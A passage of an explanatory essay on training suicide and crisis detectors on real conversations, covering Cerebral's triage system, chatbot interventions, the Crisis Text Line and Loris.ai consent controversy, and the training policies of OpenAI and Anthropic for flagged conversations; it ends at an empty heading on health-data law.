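# Training safety classifiers on the conversations of people in crisis

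## How crisis detectors work and why developers want real conversations

A crisis detector is a program that scores what people write for signs of suicide risk, self-harm or acute distress. Crisis helplines use detectors to decide whom a counsellor should answer first, online therapy companies use them to alert clinicians, and AI chatbot makers run them on the general public's chats. A detector is a classifier, a model that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already sorted. Many of those examples are earlier conversations in which people in crisis were asking for help.

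### One message, from text to alert

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic design in mathematical notation. A text *x* is a sequence of words or word fragments, and its label *y* is 1 if the text shows suicidal thoughts and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until those probabilities fit the labelled examples. The probability that *y* is 1 is the score. People then choose a threshold, the score above which the system counts a detection, and an intervention, the action a detection triggers.

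*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system used at Cerebral, an American online mental health provider whose patients can message their care team in a chat. In an invented example, a patient writes that she feels hopeless and has stopped answering her friends. The system first checks her message for 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, and it only scores messages that contain at least one. Hers does, so the program turns it into numbers, one for each run of one to five words. Each number is higher the more often the phrase occurs in her message and the rarer it is in other people's messages. A logistic regression multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

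Every ten minutes a script scores the latest messages and posts those above the threshold to a Slack channel. A crisis specialist reads the post, follows a link to the patient's chart, and presses one of two buttons to record whether the alert was appropriate. A database stores the response, which can later help retrain the model. The specialist can thus label a message within minutes of the patient sending it.

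In October 2022, specialists typically reviewed a message 8 to 13 minutes after it was sent. Before the system was introduced, the wait was more than nine hours, according to Cerebral's internal analysis. The study measured speed but did not establish whether patients did better as a result.

To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one real crisis, and settled on twenty. A missed crisis therefore counts as 20 and a false alarm as 1. If *p* is the probability that a message is a crisis, ignoring it has an expected loss of 20*p* and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Flagging is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048, provided the model's scores are accurate probabilities. Cerebral's working threshold was lower, at 0.01, so a message with a score of 0.02 went to a person.

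### Counting hits and misses

Suppose that a detector scans 10,000 conversations, and that in 50 of them the writer has suicidal thoughts. All the counts here are invented.

| | Suicidal thoughts present | Suicidal thoughts absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all conversations in which the condition is present, here 0.5%. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the detector flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of the other conversations that it does not flag (9,751 of 9,950, or 98%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases (45 of 244, or only 18%).

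The detector is right about 98% of ordinary conversations, but four in five of its alarms are false because ordinary conversations far outnumber those with people who have suicidal thoughts. If the same detector were used on a service where 500 of 10,000 writers have suicidal thoughts, its precision would rise to 70%.

A lower threshold finds more true cases but also raises more false alarms. An instruction to a large language model can have the same effect. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge Reddit posts, first with a balanced instruction and then with one to lean towards suspicion. Recall rose from about 85% to almost 100%, while precision, calculated from their published figures, fell from about 86% to 55%. OpenAI accepted the same trade-off for its own system, writing in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that useful recall meant tolerating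 some false positives.

### Three settings

Helplines turn to detectors because they cannot answer everyone. *When AI Listens First* (2026), a study of helpline operations, describes severe capacity shortages and callers who give up waiting. Swaminathan and colleagues report that in 2020 the main American suicide lifeline could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. If a service answers in order of arrival, someone in immediate danger may wait behind someone who is not. A detector reorders the queue. *Detecting Crisis*, from the American text service Crisis Text Line, describes a model that does this by scoring a texter's opening messages. Moderated forums face a similar problem. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes a system at ReachOut.com that sorts each new post into green, amber, red or crisis, and gives moderators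 a to-do list of everything above green. If the detector misses a case in a queue like this, the person waits longer, which can be serious, but a human will probably read the message eventually.

On a therapy platform, the person sending a message is a known patient with a chart and a clinician. Cerebral's staff also kept reading the messages that the detector had not flagged, and policy required them to refer any crisis they found to the specialists.

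A chatbot has no such safeguard. Most of its users come for other reasons, and OpenAI estimated that only 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the detector misses one of these conversations, perhaps no human will ever learn of it. A false alarm may flag a novelist or a nurse with a research question.

### What a detection sets off in a chatbot

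Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its suicide and self-harm classifier in December 2025. The classifier is a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner shows helplines for the user's country, drawn from a directory that ThroughLine maintains across more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the detection system is separate from Claude itself, and users can now also make a short safety plan with the nonprofit Koko. Anthropic sends no conversations to Koko or the helplines. Users can dismiss the banner for about two hours. The company says it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does, which is easy to defend because the intervention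 is so mild.

In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that showing a crisis number and ending the conversation is not necessarily adequate support by clinical standards, and that a referral is not a safety plan. They compared the big AI companies in early 2026 and found that nearly all offered crisis resources. As far as they could establish, none called the police or connected users directly to a human helper over self-harm. OpenAI had said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

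OpenAI goes further than showing a banner beside the conversation. It reroutes some chats to a different model, which changes the replies and so probably what the person writes next. In September 2025 the company announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that whichever model the user had picked, it would send some chats showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before answering. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. By late October, OpenAI reported that the rerouting was in place.

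Trusted Contact is the only one of these measures for adults that involves someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in May. An adult user names another adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, without a transcript or details of the chat. Parents of linked teenage accounts could already receive similar alerts.

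All of this depends on people signing up beforehand, and NPR, in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), found in September that the feature was hard to find. ChatGPT had never told the reporter about it, nor her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it, and when she asked the chatbot in voice mode, where the feature did not yet work, it first replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside said that people in her peer support groups had asked for this kind of arrangement, made in advance while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot's nudge would move people who have never told anyone and who believe they are a burden.

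### Why invented conversations fall short

All of these interventions depend on detecting a crisis, and the people who most need help often do not say outright what is wrong. Song and colleagues cite clinical research in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. They also tested how an ordinary classifier handles indirect language. They trained it on Reddit posts, half from a suicide support forum and half from a forum for teenagers. It found 96.7% of the suicidal posts in the Reddit test, but only 88.5% in a second set, where every post hinted at suicidal thoughts without stating them. The drop shows that hints are harder to detect than direct statements, but a language model wrote the second set, and measuring how well a detector handles real people's hints requires their own words.

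Risk also builds up over time. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI wrote that warning signs may be spread across many messages, or across separate chats that each look harmless. Its remedy was temporary notes, called safety summaries, that carry relevant facts from one chat to the next. Even clinicians find it hard to pinpoint when risk begins. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), the clinicians who annotated 662 simulated conversations mostly agreed that risk was present, and usually on the turn where it began, but in some transcripts they placed its start several turns apart.

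A model can learn little about that build-up from single posts, yet most research on detecting suicide risk relies on social media posts or clinical notes, according to *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026). A helpline call is a conversation, and the operator assesses the risk during it, so the label records a judgment made at the time rather than from a later reading.

Detectors can also miss a crisis because of the words a person uses. Experts compiled Cerebral's list of crisis phrases by hand, but four crisis messages from patients in the October trial contained nothing on the list. Dialect adds to the problem. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a language model over 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with texters who identified as Black. The model labelled one message in African American Language hopeful, although the texter had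 stressed being alone and not understood. Strong dialect features were rare in these texts, and the researchers think the overall patterns hold, but they consider the model's labels on such messages unreliable.

Instead of using real conversations, developers can have a language model play the person in distress. Gong and colleagues compared synthetic dialogues like these with real ones and found that the broad emotional trends were partly alike but the fine detail differed. The fine detail matters for a detector because it has to decide whether to alert someone about one message, and an average mood doesn't help with that. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a study of simulated chatbot users, warns that simulated data can also lead to invalid conclusions and misrepresent marginalised groups.

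The case for using real conversations is good, but they don't guarantee a good detector. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) call hotline chats an invaluable source of high-risk language. They had 3,309 chats from the Israeli service Sahar, and tried to separate the 312 in which volunteers and supervisors had judged an attempt likely within hours or days from those with less urgent suicidal thoughts. Their model, which counted phrases from a psychological lexicon, reached 47% precision and 49% recall. Real conversations alone were not enough to make it accurate, though the method was simple and the task is harder than telling suicidal talk from ordinary talk.

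### What the transcripts hold, and where they go

These records are highly sensitive. Sahar's volunteers tag chats for suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and depression, among other things, and the transcripts describe these in the person's own words. Because of this sensitivity, Gong and colleagues received the texts only after de-identification, the removal of details that point to a person. They also signed a data use agreement and ran every model on their own machines so that nothing went to an outside company. Saltz and Leibowicz describe chatbot users as disclosing intimate things with little clarity about who keeps the text, analyses it or trains on it. They also note that many people already hide suicidal thoughts for fear of forced hospitalisation. If people came to expect that their words would be shared, some would presumably say less, and then they would get less help and the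 detectors would be trained on worse data.

Messages from people in crisis can be used for purposes beyond the original conversation. *Text Psychometrics*, a study of Crisis Text Line conversations, suggests that its models could alert a helpline supervisor sooner or, after validation, work in places with no counsellor, such as social media. To use Cerebral's chat, patients had to give written consent to receive care. Stanford University's ethics board decided that the study of their messages was not human subjects research and needed no further review.

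Cerebral started with 10,063,900 chat messages from one year and ended with 1,202 labelled ones. In a process like this, a person first writes under terms they may not have read, and the service stores the text. Someone decides whether those terms permit secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one the person wrote for. Staff or researchers select a small part of the archive, remove identifying details, and have people or a large language model label it. Engineers train the classifier, which may retain traces of the conversations it was trained on, then set a threshold and test the result. Once the detector is running, its banners, reroutes and alerts affect what later users write, and some of those conversations go back into the archive.

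## Consent at helplines and the Crisis Text Line case

A helpline that wants to reuse old conversations can usually point to its terms of service, a contract that people accept by using the service, even if they haven't read it. Informed consent requires much more, because the person must learn what will happen to their words, understand it, be in a state to decide, and be free to refuse. An ethics board can also grant a waiver, which lets researchers proceed without asking the person. Arguments about helpline data often go wrong when someone cites one of these as proof of another.

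### What consent would take in an emergency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the Nuremberg Code, which made voluntary consent essential in medical research, as a response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments. Another encyclopedia entry with the same title, *Informed Consent*, lists the elements of consent set out by the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress. These include competence, voluntariness, disclosure and understanding, and end with the person authorizing a plan.

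In a hypothetical case, a sixteen-year-old texts a helpline at one in the morning because she is afraid of what she might do. She gets an automatic reply with a link to the terms before a counsellor responds.

Disclosure is the easiest part of consent to satisfy formally. Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*, report that Crisis Text Line sent a link to its terms before every conversation, and that the terms mentioned sharing data with researchers. But according to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data with For-Profit*, the disclosure was 50 paragraphs long. Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, adds that the terms gave the helpline broad control of the data for any purpose. A texter who read all of the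 terms would have learned that researchers might see the messages, but could not have worked out what else might happen to them.

The girl texting the helpline will not read its terms to the end. The technology scholar danah boyd, a founding member of Crisis Text Line's board, admits in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that she knew nobody would read the terms and advised her colleagues to proceed on that basis. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything that ought to be disclosed, which seems right for a patient who forgets one of a drug's rarer side effects. But the person giving consent must at least understand what they are authorizing, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* puts it, and the girl does not know that there is anything to authorize.

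Trujillo (2025), Crisis Text Line's chief executive, writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that texters must consent to the helpline's privacy policy to use the service. A texter can therefore refuse only by giving up the conversation she came for. A helpline could remove this pressure by letting people decline research and still get help, though they would then have one more question to answer before reaching anyone.

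Capacity is harder to judge. Many people in distress can still make decisions, but a helpline cannot tell from an opening text who can. Reierson thinks texters probably cannot protect their own interests at such a moment. The girl's age adds another problem, because US federal rules on research with children generally require a parent's permission as well as the child's assent. Asking her parents would reveal that she had contacted a helpline, which may be what she is afraid of.

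Helplines sometimes act without consent, and boyd defends this. When a texter's life is in imminent danger, Crisis Text Line alerts the emergency services even if the texter has not agreed. This exception is easy to justify because the danger is immediate and the texter whose consent is overridden is the person being protected. The same justification does not apply to training a classifier, which is not urgent and mostly helps other people.

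### Asking later

If training can wait, the helpline could ask for consent a week later, when the girl is calmer and no longer needs an answer from a counsellor. That would largely solve the problems of voluntariness and capacity, but it would mean contacting her again about one of the worst nights of her life, and someone else might see the message on her phone. boyd writes that the helpline often does not learn whether a texter in danger survived the night, so some requests could reach a bereaved family. She asks what the healthiest way to follow up would be and does not claim to know.

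Many people would also never reply. In an invented example, a helpline writes to 10,000 past texters, 20% answer and three-quarters of those agree, so it may use 1,500 conversations. That is enough for some purposes, but it would not be a random sample. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, graded how well Crisis Text Line conversations ended, giving low scores when, for example, the texter left abruptly. In their main dataset, 28% scored one or two out of five. People whose conversations ended badly are presumably the least likely to answer a follow-up message, so the training data would underrepresent the cases a detector most needs to catch.

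Crisis Text Line already sends an optional survey after each conversation, and adding a consent question to it would avoid contacting anyone a second time. The question would still miss many people who left early, and it would arrive while the person might still be upset. Relying on the survey also limits who is included in a dataset. Gong and colleagues, for example, could only study texters who had stated their race in it.

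### What an ethics board can waive

In the United States, university ethics committees called institutional review boards apply the federal rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Under the older wording, which Cal State San Marcos' *Waiver Regulations* reproduces, a board may waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. The current version, as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College sets it out, adds a condition for studies that use identifiable private information.

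A helpline study could plausibly meet the practicability test, since tracing a million texters would be a huge task. Whether it would meet the minimal risk test is more debatable. The rules define minimal risk as harm no greater, in probability and magnitude, than people meet in daily life or routine examinations. Exposing a crisis transcript would do far more harm than a routine examination, so the case for a waiver depends on making exposure very unlikely.

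Often, though, researchers don't need a waiver, because the rules require consent only for research on human subjects. The rules define a human subject as a living person whom the researcher interacts with, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. If a helpline removes the names first, a board may conclude that the research involves no human subjects, as Stanford's board did with Cerebral's messages. Federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" with experts in re-identification at least every four years, because removing names may not hide who wrote a text.

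The rules also leave out much of what helplines do. They apply to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, and they define research as work designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A helpline that trains a detector on its own archive to sort its queue is arguably not doing research under this definition. Reierson concludes that a nonprofit or company holding such data has no legal duty to obtain research consent, and that Crisis Text Line's ethical standards are voluntary.

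### From research programme to customer service

Crisis Text Line first used its archive internally. boyd supported using texters' messages to train counsellors and to improve the model that sets the order in which texters are answered. She describes this as using one person's data, without direct consent, to help another. She thought refusing would have been unethical, given the helpline's mission.

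Outside researchers also wanted access, and in 2016 the helpline began a pilot programme for them, which Pisani and colleagues describe. A data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions worked out the rules and helped choose projects. The helpline's own chief data scientist chaired the committee, and the helpline's executives had to approve its recommendations. Over 100 teams applied, and 20 were accepted.

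Each team needed approval from its university's ethics board. The helpline removed names and contact details, obscured other identifying details such as the name of a texter's university, and gave each team only the variables it needed. Researchers worked on a remote machine with copying and exporting switched off. Projects could not serve for-profit ventures or plan to make money from the results. The helpline went further on its public question-and-answer page, promising that there would "never ever ever" be commercial use.

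The pilot cost about $900,000 and took more staff time than expected, so the helpline switched to a few trusted partners and researchers working on site. According to Reierson, the promise about commercial use was gone from the website by 29 July 2017, a few days before the helpline told the committee that the programme would close.

Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed on 16 November 2017. On 10 January 2018 it received a licence to the helpline's de-identified transcripts, which it used to develop customer service software. According to Silicon Republic's summary, Politico later reported that Loris had promised the helpline a share of its revenue, that the helpline owned part of the company, and that the two had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half.

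boyd's account makes the decision easier to understand. The helpline was short of reliable funding, and the board had turned down offers to buy its data outright. The founder proposed selling companies the kind of training that volunteers received. The board let her do this through a separate company, whose data agreement followed the one for researchers, with controlled access to scrubbed text. Some directors saw a possible source of income. boyd voted in favour because she hoped that wider training would leave fewer people needing a crisis line, and she writes that she would not vote that way again. The board had copied the researchers' access controls but dropped their ban on for-profit projects.

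In their January 2019 paper, Pisani and colleagues wrote that the helpline had considered a separate company to manage data sharing and decided against it. They did not mention Loris, a commercial spin-off that had held its licence for a year. The statement was accurate, because the company they had in mind would have managed researchers' access, but few readers would have guessed that Loris already existed. In *Correction* (2024), the journal reported that two authors who were leaders at the helpline, one of whom chaired the ethics committee, had known about the licence. The other authors had not, and none reported benefiting financially.

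Tim Reierson, a former volunteer counsellor, published a 13-page open letter about the paper in November 2021. He objected that a link to terms could not count as consent, and that the helpline had a financial interest in appearing to source its data ethically. He also pointed out that the transcripts contain the volunteers' words as well as the texters', which made him a research subject. Trujillo answers that volunteers had accepted policies under which the helpline could share anonymized data with researchers.

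Politico published its report on Loris on 28 January 2022. The helpline replied that the relationship had always been public and the data scrubbed, and it cited the 2019 paper in its defence. According to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022), the helpline also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, as calling it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) objected that the phrase came from a 2018 letter supporting the helpline's request for callers' locations in emergencies. EPIC had based its praise on a conversation about sharing data with academics and had done no technical review, and the helpline had never discussed Loris with it.

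On the Monday, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked the helpline to end the arrangement, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. It did so that evening. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line said it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. The helpline put a short summary at the top of its terms and promised to test better ways of asking for consent without delaying anyone's access to a counsellor. Trujillo writes that the helpline never made money from the arrangement.

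The British text line Shout also changed what it told texters. In March 2020 it promised on its website that individual conversations "cannot and will not ever be shared", according to The New Daily's *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (2022). Shout had removed the promise by late 2021, and that December Imperial College London published a study that used the conversations and that its own ethics process had approved. There was no commercial spin-off, but people who had texted under the original wording had no say in the change.

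### The argument in the journal

The *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which had published the 2019 paper, took up Reierson's complaint in a set of articles in December 2024 and January 2025. Its editor, Eysenbach (2025), agrees in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that a link to terms is not necessarily informed consent and that texters in crisis can't be expected to read the terms. In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani and his co-authors concede that the terms could have been simpler. boyd had already written, "A ToS is not consent." The main disagreement is whether a helpline needs consent at all once it has removed identifying details and an independent board has reviewed the project.

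The strongest argument for training on messages without informed consent applies to the helpline's own triage model. If every texter had to give informed consent first, the model would have little training data, and someone in immediate danger might wait longer. Later texters in the same position benefit, and the data need never leave the helpline. Eysenbach also mentions the argument that people who use free online services implicitly accept data mining in exchange. That argument is much weaker here, because someone seeking help in an emergency is hardly agreeing to an exchange.

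Independent review can fail to safeguard consent when data has no identifying information. According to the paper, a university board examines the consent process and the protection of minors before any research use, but boards often treat the analysis of such data as falling outside human subjects research. In that case the board has no reason to examine consent. Removing names, which was supposed to make it acceptable to proceed without consent under a board's supervision, can therefore also remove that supervision.

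A university board also reviews only what its own researchers propose, so it had no say over Loris. The helpline's data ethics committee might have objected, but its outside members did not know about the licence and so could not stop it. Eysenbach calls the committee exemplary and says that independence is key, but its chair was a senior employee who did know about the licence.

EPIC argues that taking commercial value from someone's most vulnerable moments is wrong however carefully a company de-identifies the data. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks readers whether they would keep texting if the helpline told them that their conversation would help build a customer service tool. If many would stop, the arrangement could continue only as long as texters did not notice it. Texters would have much less reason to stop if they were told that their words might help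 the next person get an answer sooner.

Eysenbach accepts that commercial use is different and cites research showing that people trust it less than academic use. He thinks the helpline's main mistake may have been to promise never to share data commercially and then do so. But he regards Loris as a separate debate that does not undermine the 2019 guidelines. Reierson thinks this is too lenient on the researchers. *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (2025) summarises his reply as saying that the focus on separating academic from commercial use neglects the importance of speaking out against commercial sharing. He has a point, because the safeguards in the 2019 paper depended on the helpline's willingness to keep them, and it had dropped one before the paper appeared.

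### Further conditions, and the studies of 2026

Pisani has since argued for more than de-identification. In *Expanding the Role of Justice in Secondary Research Using Digital Psychological Data* (2024), he, Herington and Li wrote that the usual approach leaves a range of ethical risks unaddressed. Eysenbach lists the six further conditions they propose: researchers should produce socially valuable knowledge, share its benefits and burdens fairly, be open about how they use the data, let people withdraw their data, give those affected a say in the design, and report the results responsibly.

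A triage model could do well on value and fairness, because future texters benefit directly. Loris would have done poorly on both, because texters carried the risk while the customers were companies. Crisis Text Line lets people withdraw by texting DELETE to have their conversations and contact details removed. In the early years, boyd writes, counsellors gave texters a codeword for this if they asked. Withdrawal depends on openness, because the option is of little use to people who don't know their data is in use. It may also come too late to affect a dataset that researchers already hold or a model they have already trained.

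Helplines can give the people who use them a say on a small scale. For a report drawing on more than 2.5 million conversations, Shout consulted nine people who had used the service. They cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, but they can tell researchers which uses would feel like a betrayal.

Researchers still work with Crisis Text Line's conversations. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues used more than 1.5 million of them to predict which volunteer counsellors would improve. An ethics board approved the study, one team member works for the helpline, and the team kept the de-identified text on internal servers. Gong and colleagues, who published a study of grief conversations the same month, mention their data use agreement but don't name a board in their ethics statement. Trujillo writes that the lead researcher's institution oversees every outside collaboration, and that a board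 has reviewed the helpline's in-house research since 2023.

The conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied go back to January 2015. Someone who texted that month at fifteen is now about 26, old enough to decide for herself whether to consent if asked.

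## Consent on chatbots: opt-outs, flagged conversations and health-data law

People usually accept a chatbot's terms long before they are in crisis. In an invented example, a woman signs up for ChatGPT to get help with a cover letter, keeps the default settings, and a year later writes to the same account about suicide. Unlike the girl texting a helpline at one in the morning, she had time to read the terms and could have refused them without losing an urgent conversation, but she was thinking about a cover letter when she accepted them.

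### How a chat becomes training data

OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates a reply thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI's September 2026 US privacy policy keeps the opt-out, according to *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

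Anthropic used to need a user's permission to train on ordinary chats. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company asked everyone on its consumer plans to choose whether to allow training, and after 8 October 2025 they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because users have to pick a setting but the policy allows training unless they refuse.

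Anthropic may also train on chats that users send in as feedback and on chats flagged for safety review, according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains unless the user opts out, but everyone must choose a setting |
| Effect of opting out | No training on new conversations | No future training on new or earlier conversations |
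| Stated exceptions | Conversations the user rates | Conversations the user rates or reports, and those flagged for safety review |
| Private mode | No training on temporary chats | Incognito chats do not help improve Claude |

The setting also affects how long Anthropic keeps a chat. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days and leaves it out of future training, but this does not change models already trained on it.

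According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company unlinks a chat from the user's account before anyone reviews it for training, gives access to only a small number of staff, and filters or obscures sensitive data. A filter can remove a phone number from a crisis conversation, but removing everything sensitive would leave a detector nothing to learn from.

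Anthropic has already used crisis conversations from its feedback button, though for testing. It had newer models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles from partway through, and published the results in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The users had chosen to send in these conversations, but someone who presses thumbs-down because a reply upset her may not realise that she is also sending everything she wrote before it.

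### Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations

Under the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas, Anthropic "will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" when it has flagged a conversation for safety review, even if the user has opted out. The stated purposes are to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies and advance AI safety research. On its help page, Anthropic says only that it "may" use flagged conversations, including to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the rules on how people use Claude.

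Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations predates the opt-out. The company already reserved the right to train on them in its *Privacy Policy* from the opt-in period, but only to improve how it detects violations and enforces its rules. It has since added AI safety research as a permitted purpose, a term that could cover much of its work.

The July 2026 policy also changed how Anthropic describes its handling of flagged chats. Previously, when its systems flagged a chat for possibly breaking the Usage Policy, Anthropic unlinked it from the user's ID and used it to train internal safety models, both classifiers and models that generate text. The new wording also covers chats flagged for "harmful content". Anthropic may link a chat back to its author to enforce its terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* does not mention the new wording among the July changes. It tells users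 that they can control whether their conversations help improve Anthropic's models, but they do not have that control over flagged conversations.

### Whether a helpline banner counts as a flag

Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier can trigger a helpline banner for someone who has broken no rule. If the classifier's detection also counts as a flag for safety review, Anthropic may train on the conversation regardless of the user's settings.

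Anthropic tells users that it may use conversations flagged by its "safety classifiers", without saying which classifiers it means. There is reason to think these include its classifier for possible suicidal thoughts, because Anthropic wrote in its December 2025 post that this classifier "flags" such discussions.

Other documents, however, suggest that a plain statement of distress would not by itself get a chat flagged and used for training. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes models that flag potentially harmful content based on the Usage Policy. The *Usage Policy* prohibits promoting or facilitating suicide or self-harm, which includes asking for methods, but it does not forbid users to say that they are suicidal. A separate Anthropic policy, for people who don't use Claude, lists chats flagged for *violating* the Usage Policy among the company's training sources.

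The two documents most directly about the banner leave it unclear whether a banner alone brings a conversation under the exception. In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic writes that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, but not which conversations it uses for this. In its help article on the banner, Anthropic promises that using or ignoring the helplines has no consequences for a person's account, but does not mention training.

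Someone in crisis who asks about methods breaks the Usage Policy, so the exception applies on either reading. These users may be among those in most danger.

Suppose a woman who has turned training off writes that she wants to die, sees the banner, and later deletes the chat. If Anthropic treats the chat like any other, it removes it from storage within 30 days. If its systems flagged the chat as a Usage Policy violation, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven years.

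### The case for the exception and the case against

The exception is easiest to defend for people who misuse the product. Fraudsters have broken rules they accepted, and letting them opt out would make it harder for Anthropic to recognise fraud. A person who says she is suicidal has done nothing wrong, so using her conversation has to be justified by how it can help other people.

A crisis detector has to be trained on the kind of cases it is meant to find, and people who turn training off may write about a crisis differently from people who leave it on, for example by hinting more. A detector trained without their messages would probably miss more of these people when they are in crisis, and they would then be less likely to see a helpline number. The woman in the example also benefits from a detector that may have been trained on earlier users' conversations.

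But she may have turned training off because she expected to write things like this. With the exception, her opt-out then protects her recipes and cover letters but not the conversation she most wanted to keep out of training.

The argument that a company needs conversations from people who refuse is also weaker for a very large company. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculated that if ChatGPT has 900 million users, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% comes to more than 1.35 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in a hundred of them gave permission for a single conversation, OpenAI would have 13,500 conversations in a week, about eleven times the number of labelled messages Cerebral had for its detector. A smaller company would have fewer. At ChatGPT's scale, the better argument for overriding a refusal is that volunteers may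 be unrepresentative.

### Asking for volunteers

A company could ask users separately whether it may use conversations in which it detects signs of a crisis. It could ask in the settings or a few days after a banner appeared. This would make permission much clearer than a general training setting does, because users would know what kind of conversation they were agreeing to share. Anthropic already recruits volunteers for other research. Under its July 2026 policy, as ConductAtlas recorded it, the company collects participants' answers in studies, surveys and interviews and may combine them with other data from their accounts.

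Asking users for consent creates the same self-selection problem as a helpline's follow-up message. In an invented example, 10,000 users are in crisis, and half say so directly while half only hint at it. If 3% of the direct group and 1% of the hinting group agree to share their conversations, the company gets 150 direct conversations and 50 indirect ones. A detector trained on them would learn mostly from the easier cases.

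The company could correct the balance by giving each indirect conversation three times the weight in training. But to check that three is the right number, it would have to find out how many of the people who never agreed had hinted at a crisis, which means at least running a program over their chats. Weighting also adds no new conversations, so the detector would still be trained on only 50 examples of how people hint.

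Data collected without asking is biased too. Training by default leaves out everyone who opted out, and flagged conversations leave out every crisis the detector missed. An opt-in sample could still be good enough for many purposes, especially if the company reported how many people it asked and how many agreed.

### Health data in European and American law

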